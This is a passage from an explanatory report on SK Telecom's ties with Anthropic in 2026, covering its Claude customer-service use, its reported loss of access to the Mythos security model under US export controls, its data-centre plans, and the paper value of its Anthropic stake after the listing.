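Claude may still be that model. In its 2025 interview with Mann, SKT wrote that Anthropic was working closely with it on the Telco LLM. But SKT also has its own alternative, A.X. SK Telecom's *A.X LLM Series* lists customer-service chatbots and internal document search among the uses of A.X. SKT's consumer app has used A.X to summarise phone calls since May 2025, which is similar to the after-call work that Claude did for agents. SKT could have moved some or all of that work to A.X without announcing it.

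SKT's service awards do not show that the AI improved service. The call-centre award in May continued a run that began in 2012, long before the Telco LLM, and SKT's rivals KT and LG U+ won recognition in the same survey. In September SKT also came top in a separate call-centre quality index for the fifth year running (전, 2026, *SKT, 콜센터품질지수 5년 연속 최우수...AI는 반복업무, 상담사는 공감*). That run also began before SKT introduced the model.

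By 2026, using Claude in customer service no longer set SKT apart from its competitors. The Asia Business Daily reported that KT had added both ChatGPT and Claude to its customer-service technology, though it is not known whether KT fine-tuned Claude as SKT had.

Even if SKT has stayed with Claude, it has probably replaced the version used in the Amazon experiment. Anthropic had already released Claude Sonnet 4.5 by September 2025, and a fine-tuned model usually lasts only as long as its base model. For example, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was winding down its fine-tuning platform and that customers' fine-tuned models would stop working once it retired their base models.

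Newer models may also need less adaptation. *TelAgentBench* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025), a study by SKT researchers, tested AI agents on Korean telecom tasks that included planning and using software tools. It found large differences between models that reason explicitly before answering and those that do not. Claude 3 Sonnet is in the second group. A recent Claude model with a good prompt and SKT's document search might well outperform the fine-tuned 2024 version, but SKT has not published that comparison.

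## What became of the partnership and the stake by late 2026?

By late 2026, SKT's ties with Anthropic had moved from customer service towards security and data centres. In June 2026, SKT gained early access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. It reportedly lost that access within days because US officials suspected it of links to China, which SKT denied. There is no public evidence that it regained access. SKT had invested about $200 million in Anthropic, and its stake was worth about $3.75 billion after Anthropic's first day on the stock market in November. No sale of its shares had been reported by early December.

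### Security and a second investment

SKT had good reason to want help with security. In 2025 hackers caused a large leak of its customers' personal data, and about 650,000 subscribers left. SKT compensated customers in part with a 50% discount on mobile charges. Its net profit for the year fell 73% to 375.1 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom*.

SKT announced on 4 June 2026 that it had joined Project Glasswing (박, 2026, *SKT, 앤트로픽 '프로젝트 글래스윙' 합류…미토스 접근 권한 획득*). Under this programme, Anthropic gives selected organisations early access to its Mythos model so that they can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers exploit them. SKT planned to test the model under strict rules and use it to protect its core network and services.

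Two days earlier, Anthropic had added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to the programme, according to Shin (2026) in *US export controls on Mythos*. They included Samsung Electronics, the Korea Internet & Security Agency and SK hynix, a memory-chip maker that also belongs to SK Group. 안 (2026) reported in *SKT, 美 앤트로픽 추가 투자…"전략적 협력 이어갈 것"* that SKT was the only Asian mobile carrier in the programme.

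On 10 June SKT's chief executive, Jung Jae-heon, told reporters in Tokyo that SKT had also bought more Anthropic shares in the company's $65 billion Series H round. Jung said SKT got the opportunity because it was an early investor, and that it cared more about continuing the partnership than profiting from a stock market listing. He added that the two companies' security work had recently made good progress. It is unclear whether SKT had lost its access to Mythos by then.

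### The export controls

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was meant for general use, while only a small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5. SKT had joined the programme before this release, so its original access must have been to an earlier version of Mythos.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national. Kahn (2026) reported that the order included foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

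On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

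### Why SKT reportedly lost access

The reasons for SKT's removal are much less certain, because they come mainly from anonymous officials. *앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 韓 통신사 의혹…통신3사 "연관 없다"* (서, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report of 15 June that cited two unnamed White House officials. The officials said the government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos. Anthropic later disclosed that it had given access to about 50 more.

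Anthropic did not identify the additional organisations for several days, and the administration began to consider export controls, according to Financial News (2026). When officials saw the names, they reportedly found a South Korean telecom company that they suspected of ties to China. The Post, which cited anonymous officials, did not name the company. Anthropic itself said it had quickly revoked the carrier's access.

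Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing Wired, identified the company as SKT. It reported that shortly after the June expansion, the White House asked Anthropic to remove SKT, and that Anthropic complied immediately. The White House had not threatened export controls at that point.

The identification is credible. SKT had publicly announced its access to Mythos less than two weeks earlier. Of Korea's other two main carriers, LG U+ said it had never applied for Mythos, and KT said it had found no issue involving Anthropic.

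SKT replied that the anonymous claims were unverified and that it had no links to China. It also said it was unrelated to the incident, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. But as quoted in the Korean press, SKT did not say whether Anthropic had revoked its access.

It is also uncertain whether the affair contributed to the export controls. The officials told the Post that it had increased the White House's distrust of Anthropic. Anthropic attributes the controls to a separate concern that Amazon researchers had identified about Fable 5's safeguards, and its account does not mention a Korean carrier. The two explanations could both be true, since officials who already distrusted Anthropic might have reacted more strongly to the concern about safeguards.

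Fortune (2026) reported on 14 June that an Anthropic spokesperson had also said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company. This statement is harder to reconcile with the officials' account. They could both be true if the spokesperson meant only the talks about the 12 June order, or if the White House asked Anthropic to remove SKT without explaining why.

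### SKT's business in China

SKT does very little business in China. Tom's Hardware found that SKT earned about $1.9 million there in 2024 and employed seven people. By comparison, its worldwide revenue in 2025 was about 17.1 trillion won, or more than $11 billion.

SKT's past ties were much larger. In 2004 it formed a joint venture called UNISK with China Unicom, a state-owned carrier. Two years later it invested $1 billion in China Unicom bonds, which it converted into a stake of about 6.6%. SKT sold that stake in 2009 for $1.3 billion, but its 2025 filing with US regulators still listed an investment in UNISK worth about $17 million.

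SKT's claim to have no links to China is therefore not literally true, although these remaining links are too small to suggest much Chinese influence over the company. Tom's Hardware connects the concern to SK Group, whose companies have extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. That does not fully explain the concern either, because SK hynix belongs to the same group and received Mythos in the same expansion, yet Tom's Hardware reports no request to remove it. The officials may have had information about SKT that they did not share, but they have published no evidence against SKT.

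### Whether SKT regained access

Anthropic had reportedly removed SKT's access before the export controls began, so the end of the controls did not necessarily restore it. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more of its American and international Glasswing partners. The next day it announced that access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was "now restored", but it did not list the organisations that could use Mythos 5. Neither SKT nor Anthropic appears to have announced SKT's return to the programme.

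SKT probably lost little at first. Shin reported that Korean members had received login credentials but had not begun active use when the controls came. A longer exclusion would matter more, because SKT would have to search for flaws without a model that Anthropic considers better at finding them than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 would be only a partial substitute, since its safeguards also block some legitimate security work.

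The episode also strengthened the case for Korean models such as SKT's A.X. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI planning, called the controls a consequence of technological dependence and argued that countries need their own capabilities for when cooperation fails. But A.X could not simply replace Mythos, because K2 was weak at command-line tasks, which are common in security work.

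### From customer service to data centres

The dispute did not end the partnership. Anthropic opened an office in Seoul on 17 June, five days after the controls began. It also signed a memorandum of understanding with the science ministry and named SKT among its local partners.

In July SKT and Anthropic signed their own memorandum on building AI data centres in Korea with a capacity of about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic would take part in SKT's project and could become a major customer as well as an investment. But a memorandum usually isn't binding. By mid-November there was no confirmation that the companies had signed a contract specifying how much capacity Anthropic would use or for how long, according to 전 (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 앞둔 SKT...지분 매각·AI 투자 재원에 달린 셈법*.

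A firm contract would be valuable to SKT because it wants to use customers' commitments to attract outside investors. In November it said its subsidiary SK Hyper was negotiating with three or four global companies. It hoped to secure enough demand for the first phase by mid-2027 and to start opening the centres in the second half of 2029.

SKT's position as Anthropic's "premier partner" for selling Claude in Korea is less clear. Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO* that in October 2026 LG CNS became the first company in Korea to gain preferred status in Anthropic's official partner programme. Samsung SDS had also agreed in July to introduce Claude to about 70,000 employees across the Samsung group. SKT may still sell Claude, but it no longer has an obvious lead over its Korean competitors.

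### How a smaller percentage became worth more

By June 2026, new share issues had diluted SKT's original stake of about 2% to about 0.3%, according to DigitalToday. The stake still gained value because investors were paying far more for each share. At Anthropic's Series H valuation of $965 billion, 0.3% was worth $2.9 billion.

SKT's actual stake was probably slightly lower. SKT valued its holding at 3.505 trillion won at the end of June, which is 0.24% of DigitalToday's 1,471 trillion won valuation of Anthropic. Later estimates of about 0.2% are consistent with this.

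SKT held 3,860,330 shares at the end of June. It had bought 157,189 of them in the first half of the year for about 134 billion won, according to 성 (2026), in *'초대어' 美 앤트로픽 IPO 임박⋯SKT 주가 92% '껑충'*. 전 gives the price as 139.9 billion won, which fits the accounts better. SKT's stake was worth 1,376.2 billion won at the end of 2025, and adding that price and a reported valuation gain of 1,988.9 billion won gives exactly 3,505 billion won.

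In September Anthropic split each share into ten, which gave SKT about 38.6 million shares without changing the value of its stake. Anthropic then sold shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November. 유 (2026) reported in *앤트로픽 상장에 투자자도 '잭팟'···SKT 지분 5조원, 아마존·구글은 479조원* that the price reached $115.10 that day and closed at $97.17. The table shows the value of 38.6 million shares at each price.

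| Price on 19 November | Value of SKT's stake | Multiple of the $204 million invested |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00, offer price | $3.20 billion | 15.7 |
| $115.10, highest price | $4.44 billion | 21.8 |
| $97.17, closing price | $3.75 billion | 18.4 |

金融界's *30亿美元浮盈之外* (2026) puts SK Telecom's total investment in Anthropic at $204 million. Nearly half of that was spent on shares bought in 2026, but those shares made up only about 4% of the holding. Almost all of the gain came from the earlier shares, which were worth $3.6 billion at the closing price, compared with about $153 million for the 2026 shares.

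Some reports put the holding at about 40 million shares rather than 38.6 million, because the original investment included protection against dilution, which could entitle SKT to more ordinary shares when it converts its preferred ones. SKT has not confirmed this. At the first-day closing price, 40 million shares would be worth about $3.89 billion.

### Why the gain is only on paper

SKT has not sold its shares, so its gain is on paper and the listing gave it no cash to spend on data centres or dividends. Bloomberg estimated the gain at nearly 4 trillion won at the offer price, according to 이데일리's *블룸버그 "SKT, 앤스로픽 IPO에 4조원 평가이익"* (2026). That was about ten times SKT's net profit for 2025.

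The amount can also change quickly. Between the first day's highest price and the close, SKT's stake lost about $690 million in value, more than three times what SKT had invested in total. The value in won also depends on the exchange rate.

SKT probably cannot sell yet. Existing shareholders in a newly listed company usually accept a lock-up, a period during which they may not sell. Lee Seung-woong, an analyst at Yuanta Securities, expected SKT's lock-up to end in mid-May 2027 (성, 2026, *SKT, 앤트로픽 상장 후 차익 매물⋯8%대 '급락'*), about six months after the listing. SKT has not published the terms, and 전 reported that a confidentiality agreement covers both the lock-up and any conditions for ending it early.

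### Whether SKT will sell

SKT became more willing to discuss selling its stake during 2026, but it did not commit to a sale. On its February earnings call, it declined to say whether it would sell the stake or use it to pay dividends. The question was awkward because SKT had just cancelled its year-end dividend after the hacking incident. SKT also said its contract prevented it from disclosing the exact size of the stake.

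In June, Jung said SKT had no immediate plan to sell because it was not in financial difficulty and still had work to do with Anthropic. SKT's position was reportedly the same in late October, when *SKT, 지분가치 4.5조~6조..."지분 매도 없다. 협력 목적 커"* (정, 2026) quoted a denial that SKT would sell and gave cooperation as the main purpose of the holding.

On 4 November, SKT's chief financial officer, Park Jong-seok, said the company would decide whether to sell its stake based on its business ties with Anthropic, market conditions and how much money it needed for growth. If it sold, it would choose how to use the proceeds based on its financial condition and its long-term investment plans, including data centres.

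Korean reporters interpreted these remarks differently. Lee wrote that SKT was "weighing a sale", while an industry source told 전 that SKT was not currently considering one. 전's reading fits Park's words better, because Park described criteria for a future decision and did not announce a review. Still, the remarks left more room for a sale than the October denial had.

No sale had been reported by 7 December, when *'앤트로픽 수혜주' 엇갈린 주가⋯SKT 울고 LG씨엔에스 웃었다* (성, 2026) again gave mid-May as the expected end of the lock-up. SKT's shares had nearly doubled between January and August, partly because investors expected Anthropic to list. They had fallen about 10% since the listing, as some investors took profits and others waited to see when SKT would turn its gain into cash.

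SKT's shareholders may learn more before the lock-up ends, because the company has promised to explain its next dividend policy before it decides the dividend for the first quarter of 2027. It aims to keep dividends at or above their current level.
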